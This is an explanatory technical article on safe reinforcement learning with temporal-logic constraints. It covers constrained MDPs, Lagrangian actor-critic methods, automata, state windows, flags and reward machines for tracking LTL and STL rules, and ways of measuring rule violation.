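# Safe reinforcement learning with temporal-logic constraints and Lagrangian actor-critic methods

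## The learning problem, the networks and the logic

Safe reinforcement learning with temporal-logic constraints trains an agent, such as a robot or car controller, to earn as much reward as it can while keeping violations of a rule within a set limit. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order or timing of events, and a computer can check it step by step. For instance, a rule might require a car to stop at the line before it enters a junction. Lagrangian actor-critic methods train the agent with several neural networks. An actor chooses actions, and critics estimate future reward and violations. A number called the Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, sets how heavily violations count against reward, and most versions raise and lower it during training.

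"Safe" here means only that the agent meets a limit on an average over many runs. It may still break the rule occasionally, and it may do so often early in training.

### States, actions and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$, a number that measures how well it is doing. The world then moves to a new state. The policy, $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It can choose one action for each state or assign a probability to every action, and in the methods here it is a neural network trained by adjusting its parameters. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, also called an episode or a rollout, according to *Part 1* of OpenAI's tutorial on reinforcement learning.

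The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that still matters. This is a difficulty for temporal rules, which can depend on earlier events that the state may not record.

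The return is the total reward of a trajectory, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The agent's aim is to make the expected return as large as possible:

$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 with discount factor $\gamma=0.99$ is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent does better by reaching it sooner. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run has no end. If we interpret $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the run stops at the next step, $\gamma=0.99$ gives a horizon of roughly 100 steps.

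### Actor and critics

The value $V^\pi(s)$ of a state is the return to expect from there on under the policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. Their difference is the advantage,

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s),$$

which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in that state. If a car approaching a junction can expect a return of 10, and braking now would give 12, then braking has an advantage of 2.

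An actor-critic method trains a policy network, the actor, alongside a second network, the critic, which estimates $V$ or $Q$. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Without a critic, the agent would have to wait for each run to end and use the actual return, which varies so much between runs that learning is slow. With a critic, it can make a rough estimate of the advantage from a single step, $r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, where $s'$ is the next state. For example, if the critic values the current state at 10 and the next at 11, the step earns a reward of 1, and $\gamma=0.99$, the estimate is $1+0.99\times 11-10=1.89$. This estimate is less noisy than a full return, but it inherits the critic's errors. Under a constraint, the agent normally has another critic that does the same for costs.

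Actor-critic methods differ in which data they learn from. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is on-policy, meaning it learns from trajectories of the current policy. It takes several update steps on each batch and then discards it. To stop the policy from moving too far on one batch, PPO takes the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability when the agent collected the data, and clips that ratio to a band around 1. With a band of 20%, once a good action has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further does not increase the objective.

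Off-policy methods keep old experience in a store, the replay buffer, and draw on it again and again. They need fewer interactions with the environment for that reason, as *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) explains in its comparison with PPO. Three of them recur in the literature on temporal constraints:

- Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) has an actor that outputs a single action, such as a steering angle. Training shifts that action in the direction in which the critic's $Q$ rises. Because such an actor never experiments by itself, the agent adds noise to its actions while it gathers data.
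- Twin delayed DDPG (TD3) trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, since a single critic tends to be too optimistic. It also updates the actor less often than the critics and adds a little noise to the actions in the critics' training targets.
- Soft actor-critic (SAC) keeps a random policy and pays a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The bonus encourages exploration and, according to *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), steadies training. A later version of SAC has twin critics too.

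### The constrained problem

To bring in a rule, the designer adds a second number at each step: a cost $c_t\ge 0$ that records violation. Its expected discounted sum is $J_C(\pi)$. An MDP with one or more such costs, each with a limit, is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). With a single cost the problem reads

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) states the problem in this form for simulated driving. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and there is no discounting, $J_C$ is the probability of a collision, and a limit of $d=0.01$ allows collisions in up to one in a hundred runs.

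Separating the reward from the rule makes sense when the rule defines the task and the reward measures how well the agent does it. Ikemoto and Ushio (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, have in mind a system that must complete a timed task using as little fuel as possible. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, give the example of a robot whose rule lists waypoints to reach and obstacles to avoid, while its reward covers energy use and smooth motion.

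One could pick a weight $w$ by hand and maximise $J_R-wJ_C$ with an ordinary algorithm, but the $w$ that corresponds to a given limit $d$ is not known in advance. Suppose a courier robot can take a long route with $J_R=10$ and $J_C=0$, or a short one with $J_R=15$ and $J_C=0.5$. The short route scores higher when $w$ is below 10 and lower when $w$ is above 10. If the limit is $d=0.1$, the best policy takes the short route in one run out of five, for an average reward of 11. No fixed weight makes this policy the only optimum, because at $w=10$ every mixture of the routes scores the same, and at any other weight always taking the same route is best. Doubling the reward scale would also move the tipping point to 20, so the old weight would no longer give the same trade-off.

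Some researchers, such as Shah and colleagues, accept the tuning. They hold the weight fixed during training, and the user can raise it and retrain until the agent follows the rule well enough. Lagrangian methods instead use the multiplier $\lambda$ as the weight and adjust it during training according to how the measured cost compares with $d$. They work with most of the algorithms above. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, lists versions for PPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC, among others. It also warns that the starting value and learning rate of $\lambda$ still need some hand-tuning, because large values can leave the agent with little reward and small ones can let violations through.

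### Rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from atomic propositions, statements such as "collision" or "the light is green" that are true or false at each step. It joins them with "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "implies" ($\to$), and adds operators for time: $X$ (next), $F$ (eventually), $G$ (always) and $U$ (until). A formula is true or false of a whole sequence of steps, in principle an infinite one. Some examples, read aloud:

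- $G\,\neg\text{collision}$: "always, no collision", that is, never collide.
- $F\,\text{goal}$: "eventually, the goal".
- $\text{stopped}\;U\;\text{green}$: "stay stopped until the light is green". The standard "until" also requires that the light does turn green at some point.
- $G\,F\,\text{dock}$: "always, eventually, the dock". However late it is, another visit to the dock still lies ahead, so the robot returns to it for ever.

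A formula can sound right in words but allow behaviour it was meant to forbid. Zhang and colleagues offer $G(\text{intersection}\to F\,\text{green})$ as a driving rule, meaning that entering an intersection is eventually followed by a green light. A car that drives straight through a red light satisfies this formula if the light later turns green. The formula $G(\text{red}\to\neg\text{enter})$ would forbid this. Shah and colleagues describe $F(y)\wedge X(F(r))$ as reaching the yellow region and then the red one, but a run that visits red at step 5 and yellow at step 9 also satisfies it. To enforce the order, one formula must be nested inside the other, as in $F(y\wedge X F r)$. Such errors matter more here than in a document for human readers because an agent optimises the formula it is given.

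Signal temporal logic (STL) differs from LTL in two ways. Its basic statements are inequalities about real-valued signals, such as "the distance to the car ahead is at least 5 metres", and its operators carry time bounds. $G_{[0,10]}$ means "at every step from now to 10 steps ahead", and $F_{[0,3]}$ means "at some step within the next 3". If $A$ and $B$ stand for being in two regions of a room, then

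$$G_{[0,900]}\big(F_{[0,99]}A\;\wedge\;F_{[0,99]}B\big)$$

says that in every stretch of 100 steps starting between step 0 and step 900, the robot visits both regions, in either order. STL also assigns each trajectory a signed margin, its robustness, which is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula with room to spare and negative when it falls short.

LTL can express time bounds when time moves in discrete steps, because "within 3 steps" means "now, or in one step, or in two, or in three". Ikemoto and Ushio's statement that LTL cannot express time bounds is therefore slightly too strong for discrete time. However, the formula becomes unwieldy for a bound of 100 steps, and this approach does not work for signals in continuous time.

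### What a finite run can settle

LTL formulas describe infinite sequences, but every training run is finite, so how much a run can reveal depends on the formula. The definitions below come from runtime verification, the study of programs, called monitors, that watch a system while it operates. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) calls a finite run a bad prefix for a formula if every possible continuation violates the formula, and a good prefix if every continuation satisfies it. A monitor's verdict is true for a good prefix, false for a bad prefix and a question mark for a run that is neither, in the notation of Bollig's *Runtime Verification* (2026).

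Safety rules are those that a finite run can permanently violate. "Never collide" is the standard example, because nothing that happens after a collision can undo the violation. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines safety properties this way, so any execution that violates one has an identifiable point at which something irremediable happened. But no finite run can confirm "never collide", because a collision may always come one step later.

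"Reach the goal eventually" is the reverse case. Once the agent arrives, the rule is fulfilled for good, but no finite run, however long, can prove that the agent will never arrive. A rule whose fulfilment can always be confirmed from a finite run is called a co-safety rule.

There are also rules that no finite run can settle. "Return to the dock for ever" has neither good nor bad prefixes, because after any finite run the agent could either keep returning or stop. *Monitorability of $\omega$-regular languages* (2010) observes that many rules commonly used for checking programs on paper are like this, so a monitor for them would never reach a verdict. Alpern and Schneider's term, liveness, is broader. It covers every rule that can still be satisfied after any finite run, which includes both reaching the goal and returning to the dock for ever.

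Many useful rules mix these features. While a car waits at a red light, "stay stopped until green" is undecided. It becomes permanently true when the light changes, or permanently false if the car moves first. If the light stays red forever, the rule is violated, but a monitor can never detect the violation while the car waits. Alpern and Schneider split "until" into a safety part (no moving before green) and a liveness part (green eventually comes), and proved that every property of infinite executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

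The designer therefore has to decide how to treat unfinished runs in training. A collision can trigger a cost at the step where it occurs. A run that ends short of the goal is formally undecided, but the designer will normally want to count it as a failure. For endless tasks, the agent needs a substitute measure, such as a count of visits. STL formulas with bounded operators avoid the problem because their truth depends on a fixed number of steps. For example, the two-region formula above depends only on steps up to 999.

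### A rule the current state cannot express

An ordinary CMDP cost, $c(s,a)$, depends on the current state and action, which is enough for some traffic rules. For example, if the state includes the colour of the light, a cost of 1 for crossing the line on red fully captures $G(\text{red}\to\neg\text{enter})$.

If the state contains only position and speed, a cost $c(s,a)$ cannot capture a stop-sign rule, because compliance depends on what the car did earlier. The rule requires a car to stop at the line before it enters the junction, or in LTL, $\neg\text{junction}\;U\;\text{stopped at line}$. Suppose two cars cross the line at 8 km/h, one having just pulled away from a full stop a metre back and the other having slowed from 50 km/h without stopping. They are in the same state and take the same action, so $c(s,a)$ assigns them the same cost. A cost of zero leaves the violation unpenalized,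 while a positive cost also penalizes the car that stopped. Changing the weight on the cost does not help, because both cars still receive the same penalty. A penalty on speed near the line would only encourage slow driving, which the rule does not require.

The state lacks only a record of whether the car has stopped since it reached the sign. Once the state includes this, a cost on crossing the line without having stopped is again a function of state and action. Methods for LTL add this memory with a small automaton, a finite machine that records progress through the formula, and methods for STL often keep a window of recent states.

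### From constrained decisions to temporal logic

The parts of this subject developed separately. Operations researchers had studied decision processes with cost limits for decades before Eitan Altman's monograph *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* appeared in 1999. Temporal logic entered computer science in 1977, when Amir Pnueli proposed it for reasoning about programs. In the same year, Leslie Lamport described the distinction between safety and liveness that Alpern and Schneider later made precise. These computer scientists wanted to verify programs, and their work did not involve learning.

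Early work combining reinforcement learning with temporal logic used the formula in place of the reward, so satisfying the formula was the whole task. Shah and colleagues trace the use of LTL as an objective for learning agents to work by Sadigh and colleagues in 2014 and Hasanbeig and colleagues in 2018, among others. For STL, Aksaray and colleagues applied Q-learning, a classical method that stores one value for each state and action in a table, to satisfying a formula. Venkataraman and colleagues then made the table smaller by replacing the history of past states with flags.

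Later work treated the formula as a constraint on another objective. Kalagarla and colleagues set up learning under STL constraints as a CMDP, still using tables, and Voloshin and colleagues did the same for LTL in 2022 with a finite set of states. Tables do not extend to continuous positions, speeds and steering angles. Ikemoto and Ushio handled these in 2022 by combining an STL constraint and a Lagrange multiplier with DDPG and SAC. Shah and colleagues applied LTL constraints to continuous control in 2024, and Zhang and colleagues used them in PPO in 2026.

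## How a temporal formula is tracked during an episode

Rules with time bounds can depend on the past just as the stop-sign rule does, as a small example from Ikemoto and Ushio shows. A system with a single coordinate $x$ has to obey

$$G_{[0,10]}\big(F_{[0,3]}(-2.5\le x\le 0)\;\wedge\;F_{[0,3]}(0\le x\le 2.5)\big),$$

which means that in any four consecutive steps starting between step 0 and step 10, it must visit both the negative and the positive region. Suppose that $x=1.5$ now. If the last four positions were $-0.5$, $0.5$, $1.0$ and $1.5$, the system was last in the negative region three steps ago. It has to return on the very next step, or four steps will have gone by without a visit. If the positions were $-1.5$, $-2.5$, $-0.5$ and $1.5$, the last visit was one step ago, and the system can stay where it is for two more steps. A network that receives only the number 1.5 cannot tell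 these cases apart.

The missing memory can come from an automaton, from a window of recent states, or from a few counters known as flags.

### Translating a formula into an automaton

Take the rule $F(y\wedge X F r)\wedge G\,\neg b$: visit yellow, visit red at some later step, and never enter blue. To translate it by hand, we ask after each step what remains to be done. "Eventually $\varphi$" means that $\varphi$ holds now or that "eventually $\varphi$" holds from the next step. "Always $\varphi$" means that $\varphi$ holds now and that "always $\varphi$" holds from the next step. If the agent is in none of the coloured regions, the whole formula remains. Once it visits yellow, what remains is $F r\wedge G\,\neg b$. (It could also start over with another visit to yellow, but that would require a visit to red as well, so this option adds nothing.) After red, only $G\,\neg b$ remains, and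 after blue nothing can repair the run. There are four different remainders, so the automaton has four states:

| State | What remains | Next state if the agent avoids blue |
|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | Yellow, then red, and no blue | $q_1$ on yellow, otherwise $q_0$ |
| $q_1$ | Red, and no blue | $q_2$ on red, otherwise $q_1$ |
| $q_2$ | No blue | $q_2$ |
| $q_3$ | Nothing, the rule is broken | $q_3$ |

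Blue leads from every state to $q_3$. If a run visits red, nothing, yellow, nothing, red, nothing and blue, in that order, the automaton goes through $q_0,q_0,q_1,q_1,q_2,q_2,q_3$. The first visit to red has no effect because the run has not yet visited yellow. The run violates the formula only at the last step, when it visits blue.

Software can translate any LTL formula into an automaton, as *PlatoLTL* (2026) notes. The automaton depends only on the formula, so a designer can build it before the agent takes its first step.

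### The product of environment and automaton

The agent now learns in a product MDP, whose states are pairs $(s,q)$ of an environment state and an automaton state. Let $L(s)$ be the set of propositions that are true in $s$, and $\delta$ the automaton's transition function. For an ordinary action $a$,

$$P^\times\big((s',q')\mid(s,q),a\big)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a)&\text{if } q'=\delta(q,L(s')),\\ 0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

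The environment moves as before, and the automaton updates deterministically. Definitions differ slightly in timing. Shah and colleagues have the automaton read the new state, as here, but also the starting state before the first action, so starting on yellow counts as visiting it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) has the automaton read the state the agent is leaving, so its record lags by one step.

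During training, a program runs the automaton alongside the environment and gives the networks both states, so nobody has to write out the product in full. In the driving simulator CARLA, Zhang and colleagues add the automaton state to the camera and vehicle data as a one-hot code, which has one input per automaton state, set to 1 for the current state and 0 for the rest. A cost for breaking the rule can then depend on the automaton's transitions.

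Shao proved that the highest probability of satisfying the formula in the original environment equals the highest probability of satisfying the automaton's acceptance condition in the product. According to *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a policy that picks one fixed action for each pair $(s,q)$ can achieve this probability. This applies when satisfying the formula is the only goal, but with a separate reward and a limit $d$, the best policy may have to randomise, as the courier robot did.

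### Endless rules and the jump

A Büchi automaton marks some states as accepting, and it accepts an endless run if the run visits at least one of them infinitely often. In the example above, $q_2$ is the accepting state. An accepted run reaches $q_2$ and stays there forever, whereas a run that later enters blue visits $q_2$ only a finite number of times and is rejected.

The criterion matters more for patrols. Shah and colleagues use the rule $G(Fr\wedge Fy\wedge Fg)\wedge G\,\neg b$, which requires the agent to visit the red, yellow and green regions infinitely often and never enter blue. Their automaton has a cycle that advances on red, then yellow, then green, and passes through the accepting state once per lap, so visiting that state infinitely often means completing infinitely many laps. The automaton also has a shortcut for being in yellow and green at once, which the formula allows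 but the agent can never use because the two regions do not overlap.

A deterministic Büchi automaton, whose next state is fixed by its current state and what it reads, cannot track some rules. An example is $FG\,a$, "from some point on, stay in region $a$ for ever". Suppose such an automaton existed for this rule. If the agent stays in $a$, the automaton must eventually visit an accepting state, because staying in $a$ for ever satisfies the rule. If the agent then leaves $a$ for one step and returns to stay, the automaton must eventually visit an accepting state again, for the same reason. Repeating this for ever gives a run that the automaton accepts, although the agent leaves $a$ infinitely often and so breaks the rule.

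The usual remedy is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA). It has two parts, and within each part the next state is fixed. The only choice is whether to jump from the first part to the second, which contains all the accepting states. In Shao's example, $FG\,a\wedge G\,\neg c$, the agent may enter and leave $a$ in the first part as long as it avoids $c$. After the jump, a single step outside $a$ makes the run fail permanently. The definition in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) allows at most one jump per run, so the agent cannot undo a premature jump. The run also fails if the agent never jumps, because the first part has no accepting states.

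In the product MDP, the jump is an extra action that changes $q$ with probability 1, leaves $s$ unchanged and reads no propositions. The agent therefore has to learn when to jump as well as how to steer. Many practical rules, including the stop-sign rule and the yellow-red rule, need no jump.

Shao finds the alternatives to the LDBA awkward for learning. A deterministic Rabin automaton needs no jumps, but it requires the run to visit certain states infinitely often and others only finitely often, which is hard to express as a reward. An ordinary nondeterministic Büchi automaton can have choices at every step, which enlarges the space the agent has to search.

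### A window of recent states

For STL rules with time bounds, the simplest memory is a list of the last $\tau$ states. Its length follows from the formula's horizon, the number of steps ahead that one must see to decide whether the formula holds:

- An inequality about the current state has horizon 0.
- "And" and "or" take the larger of the two horizons.
- $G_{[a,b]}\varphi$ and $F_{[a,b]}\varphi$ have horizon $b$ plus the horizon of $\varphi$.

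Ikemoto and Ushio consider formulas of the form $G_{[0,K]}\varphi$ or $F_{[0,K]}\varphi$ and set $\tau$ to one more than the horizon of the inner formula $\varphi$. The one-dimensional rule above has an inner horizon of 3, so $\tau=4$. For the robot that must visit two regions in every stretch of 100 steps, $\tau=100$. The outer operator does not lengthen the window, because it only determines whether $\varphi$ must hold in every window or in at least one.

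At each step, the window of recent states drops its oldest state and adds the new one at the end. The next window depends only on the current window and the action, which restores the Markov property. Ikemoto and Ushio call the resulting constrained problem a $\tau$-CMDP. Its state is the window, and it has one function for the task reward and another for the STL rule.

At the start of an episode there is no history, so the method fills the window with copies of the first state. Under a rule such as "stay in the region for 50 steps", a robot that starts inside the region could therefore seem to have already stayed there for the required time. In the tests, the robot always starts outside the regions.

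The main drawback is size, since a table over windows of $\tau$ states has $m^\tau$ entries for each action if the environment has $m$ states. A neural network scales better because its input grows only in proportion to $\tau$, but with three coordinates per state and $\tau=100$, the input still has 300 numbers.

### Flags in place of the window

Most of the window is irrelevant to the rule. In the one-dimensional example, only the time since the system last visited each region matters. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, 2020) replaced the window with one flag for each timed part of the inner formula, such as $F_{[0,3]}(-2.5\le x\le 0)$. Ikemoto and Ushio adapted the flags for neural networks by having them range from $-\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12$, which centres the inputs on zero.

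Suppose a timed part has bounds $[k_s,\tau-1]$, and let $n=\tau-k_s$ be the number of window positions it covers. When a new state arrives, the flag $f$ of an "always" part $G_{[k_s,\tau-1]}\varphi$ changes to

$$f'=\begin{cases}\min\{f+\tfrac1n,\;\tfrac12\}&\text{if the new state satisfies }\varphi,\\[2pt] -\tfrac12&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the flag of an "eventually" part $F_{[k_s,\tau-1]}\varphi$ changes to

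$$f'=\begin{cases}\tfrac12&\text{if the new state satisfies }\varphi,\\[2pt] \max\{f-\tfrac1n,\;-\tfrac12\}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The "always" flag counts how many steps in a row $\varphi$ has held, and the "always" part of the formula is true when the flag reaches its maximum of $\tfrac12$. The "eventually" flag is a countdown that restarts whenever $\varphi$ holds, and the "eventually" part is true as long as the flag is above $-\tfrac12$.

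In the example, $n=4$. The flag for the positive region is $\tfrac12$ in both histories because the system is in that region now. The flag for the negative region is $-\tfrac14$ in the first history and $\tfrac14$ in the second. The network therefore receives $(1.5,\,-\tfrac14,\,\tfrac12)$ in the first history and $(1.5,\,\tfrac14,\,\tfrac12)$ in the second, so it can respond differently to each. In the first history, the system has to move at once because one more step outside the negative region would lower that region's flag to $-\tfrac12$.

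The reduction from using flags grows quickly with the time bounds. On a grid of 100 cells, a window of four states has $100^4$, or 100 million, possible values. Venkataraman and colleagues' method combines the current cell with two flags of four values each, which gives $100\times4\times4=1600$ combinations. For the two-region robot, flags reduce the network's input from 300 numbers to 5, and Ikemoto and Ushio's agent learned the rule only with the smaller input.

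The window and the flags do not keep track of the outer operator. Under $F_{[0,450]}\varphi$, for instance, a robot that has already met the requirement is free to save fuel, but its input no longer shows the success once it has passed out of the window. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla et al., 2021) adds another flag, with three possible values, for the whole formula. The run satisfies the formula exactly when this flag is 1 at the end.

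### When flags are not enough

The update rules above assume that the bounds of all timed parts end at the same step, $\tau-1$. Ikemoto and Ushio illustrate the other case with $F_{[2,4]}(x\ge0)$, part of a formula whose longest bound ends at 7. The window then has positions 0 (oldest) to 7 (newest), and the flag for this part summarises positions 2 to 4. On the next step every state shifts down by one, so the state now at position 5, from two steps ago, enters that range. Neither the current state nor the flag contains it, so the network also needs the states at positions 5 and 6.

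In general, if the earliest and latest end points differ by $D\ge1$ steps, the network needs the last $D$ states, including the current one, along with the flags. When $D=1$, it needs no earlier states, since the current state is already part of the input.

This condition excludes a very common kind of rule, "after $A$, reach $B$ within 30 steps", or $G(A\to F_{[0,30]}B)$. The tests for $A$ and $B$ have end points of 0 and 30, so the network would need 30 past and present states out of a window of 31. An automaton with clocks could track the same rule with a single number, a timer that starts at the first visit to $A$ and stops at $B$.

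### Reward machines for STL

A reward machine is an automaton that also outputs rewards. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to such machines and includes the clock readings in the product state. In one example, a taxi has to pick up its passenger before a clock passes 14. Since 14 is the largest number in the rule, all readings above it are equivalent, so a clock that counts in whole numbers needs only 16 values, 0 to 14 and "above 14". The designer writes these machines by hand.

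Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, also have the designer write the machine, but use short STL formulas to define the events that change its state. Because an event formula may refer to future steps, the program computes the lowest and highest robustness the formula could still reach, and triggers the event when one of these bounds crosses a threshold. They argue that translating a whole temporal formula instead tends to produce a large automaton in which the original task is hard to recognise.

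Venkataraman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that STL had no automaton to track history. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) build one from the formula, including formulas with arbitrary nesting and no time limit. Their automaton can split into copies. When a rule contains "and", every copy has to succeed, and each copy that must meet a deadline gets its own clock. When a rule contains "or", the agent chooses a branch with an extra action, much like the jump in an LDBA. The networks receive a memory list in which each entry holds a clock reading and the probabilities of being in each automaton state.

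These probabilities come from a soft boundary around each region. In Bozkurt and colleagues' example, the agent must eventually settle in the region from 3 to 5, and whenever it leaves after that, it must return within 1 time unit. A position exactly on the edge counts as inside with probability 0.5, and a position 0.1 further in counts with probability 0.6. One run goes as follows:

1. At $x=1.4$ the agent commits itself to the rule from then on, and all the probability moves to a "watching" state.
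2. At $x=3.1$, a share of 0.6 counts as inside. The other 0.4 counts as a departure and splits in two: 0.2 goes back to watching for future departures, and 0.2 starts a clock at zero. The watching state now holds 0.8.
3. After 0.9 time units, at $x=5.0$, half of the share on the clock counts as having returned in time, and 0.1 is still outside. The watching state sends another 0.2 to a second clock and keeps 0.6.
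4. After 0.3 more time units, at $x=3.8$, the agent is well inside. But the first clock reads 1.2, so the remaining 0.1 on it fails permanently. The second clock reads 0.3, and its 0.2 succeeds.

At the end, a probability of 0.9 counts as satisfactory, and the step's reward is proportional to it. The method's weak point is that the list gains an entry at each apparent departure. Bozkurt and colleagues cap the list at 50 entries in their experiments and treat any further entry as a failure, so a rule that creates many deadlines at once could exhaust the memory. They also do not know whether every STL formula has a limit-deterministic automaton. Without one, the expected return gives only a lower bound on the satisfaction probability.

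Tests of the method used five simulated control tasks, in which the agent had to visit a region on one side, then one on the other, without crossing outer limits. When the rule also required a return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit, agents with the memory list still satisfied it in all or nearly all runs. Success fell sharply for agents that received the last 5, 50 or 500 signal values, and for agents with a recurrent network, which learns its own memory. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it does not isolate the effect of the memory list, because the other agents trained on a different reward, the robustness of the run so far. The tasks also had no separate reward to balance against the rule, so they did not test constrained learning.

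### Choosing a form of memory

| Memory | Added to the input | Rules it can handle | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton | One number per automaton state | All of LTL, but long time bounds need many states | The translated automaton |
| Window | The previous $\tau-1$ states | STL rules whose inner part has time bounds | The time bounds in steps |
| Flags | One number per timed part | As for the window, if all bounds end within one step of each other | The time bounds in steps |
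| STL reward machine | A clock reading and a set of probabilities per entry | All of STL, as long as the list has room | The timed automaton and a cap on the list |

For the two-region robot, an ordinary automaton would have to track two countdowns of 100 values each, or up to 10,000 combinations, while flags need only two numbers. For a rule about order without deadlines, such as visiting yellow before red, the four-state automaton is small and exact. No fixed-length window is long enough for this rule, because any number of steps can pass between the two visits.

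None of these methods requires the environment's transition probabilities, but they all need a reliable way to detect events. *PlatoLTL* and *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) both assume a function that correctly reports which propositions are true in each state. In a simulator, a program can read positions and collisions directly, but a real car has to infer them from its sensors. If the detector wrongly reports that the car has stopped at a stop sign, the automaton records the stop, and the car can then drive into the junction without registering a violation. A single false reading disappears from a window or a flag within $\tau$ steps, but in an automaton it can persist for the rest of the episode. Bozkurt and colleagues' soft boundaries encourage the agent to keep a margin against small errors in position, though the noise they assume is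 a design choice, not measured from a real sensor.

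## What number the constraint puts a limit on

Once an automaton, a window or a set of flags records what the agent has done, a program can tell whether the agent has broken the rule. The constraint $J_C\le d$ limits an average over many runs, though, so the designer still has to choose what to average. There are four common choices:

- The satisfaction probability is the share of runs that obey the formula. One minus this share is the violation probability.
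- The expected robustness is the average margin by which runs satisfy the formula, with violations counting as negative.
- The expected violation count is the average number of steps per run at which the agent breaks the rule.
- The discounted cost is the usual $J_C$ of a CMDP, in which later violations count for less.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a limit on discounted cost as one of the most popular formulations, partly because discounted cost has the same form as the expected reward. A critic can therefore learn the cost in the same way as the reward.

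The four measures can rank policies differently. Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre away from people for 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 for each step at which it is closer:

| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Expected robustness | Expected count | Discounted cost ($\gamma=0.99$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: never comes closer than 1.1 m | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: never comes closer than 3 m in 80% of runs, but spends 10 steps at 0.5 m, from step 500, in the rest | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.013 |
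| C: starts every run at 0.9 m, then keeps clear | 0 | −0.1 | 1 | 1 |

Policy B has the highest expected robustness, although it fails in one run out of five and policy A never fails. Policy C does better than B on the violation count, although C breaks the rule in every run. B would satisfy a limit of $d=0.02$ on the discounted cost, because its violations come late.

### A one-off cost and the violation probability

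For a safety rule, a suitable cost makes $J_C$ equal to the violation probability. The automaton for such a rule has a trap state, which it enters as soon as the run has permanently broken the rule and never leaves. Let the cost be 1 on the step that enters the trap and 0 on every other step. The undiscounted total for a run is then 1 if the run breaks the rule and 0 if it does not, and the average over runs is

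$$J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]=\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{the run enters the trap}).$$

This case extends the earlier collision example to runs that continue after a violation. The agent must be penalized when it enters the trap, not at every step it spends there. Otherwise, a violation at step 100 of a 1,000-step run would be penalized about nine times as much as one at step 900.

Rules with a goal need one more cost, for runs that don't reach the goal. Under the rule "visit yellow, then red, and never enter blue", the agent can fail by entering blue or by running out of time. Suppose it incurs a cost of 1 on entering blue, and a cost of 1 at the end of any run that avoided blue but did not finish the sequence. The expected total cost is then the probability of failing within the episode. *Topological Approximate Dynamic Programming under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2019) uses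 the same idea but rewards success. A run earns a reward of 1 if it ends in an accepting state, so the expected total reward is the probability of satisfying the rule.

### Counting violations

Early work on automaton-based costs counted violations instead. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, built the cost from three functions. The first turns each step into a symbol, such as "left" or "right", the second feeds the symbol to an automaton, and the third assigns a cost to the automaton's new state. One of their rules forbids dithering, defined as moving left, right, left, right, or the reverse. The automaton keeps running after a violation and can register more, so the total cost of a run is the number of violations.

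*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also defines the cost of an "always" formula as the number of states that violate it. For an "until" formula, the cost is the number of steps at which the first condition fails, plus possibly one more if the second condition never comes true.

The expected number of violations is a poor measure of how many runs are free of them. Quint and colleagues set a limit of 25 on the expected cost per episode in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid. A policy that touches a hazard 25 times in every run meets this limit, and so does one that touches hazards 250 times in a tenth of its runs and never in the others. A small limit also restricts how many runs contain violations. Every violating run has a count of at least 1, so the violation probability cannot exceed the expected count,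 and a limit of 0.01 on the expected count keeps the violation probability at or below 0.01. However, such a limit rejects some acceptable policies. A policy that violates the rule for 10 steps in 0.5% of its runs has an expected count of 0.05, five times the limit.

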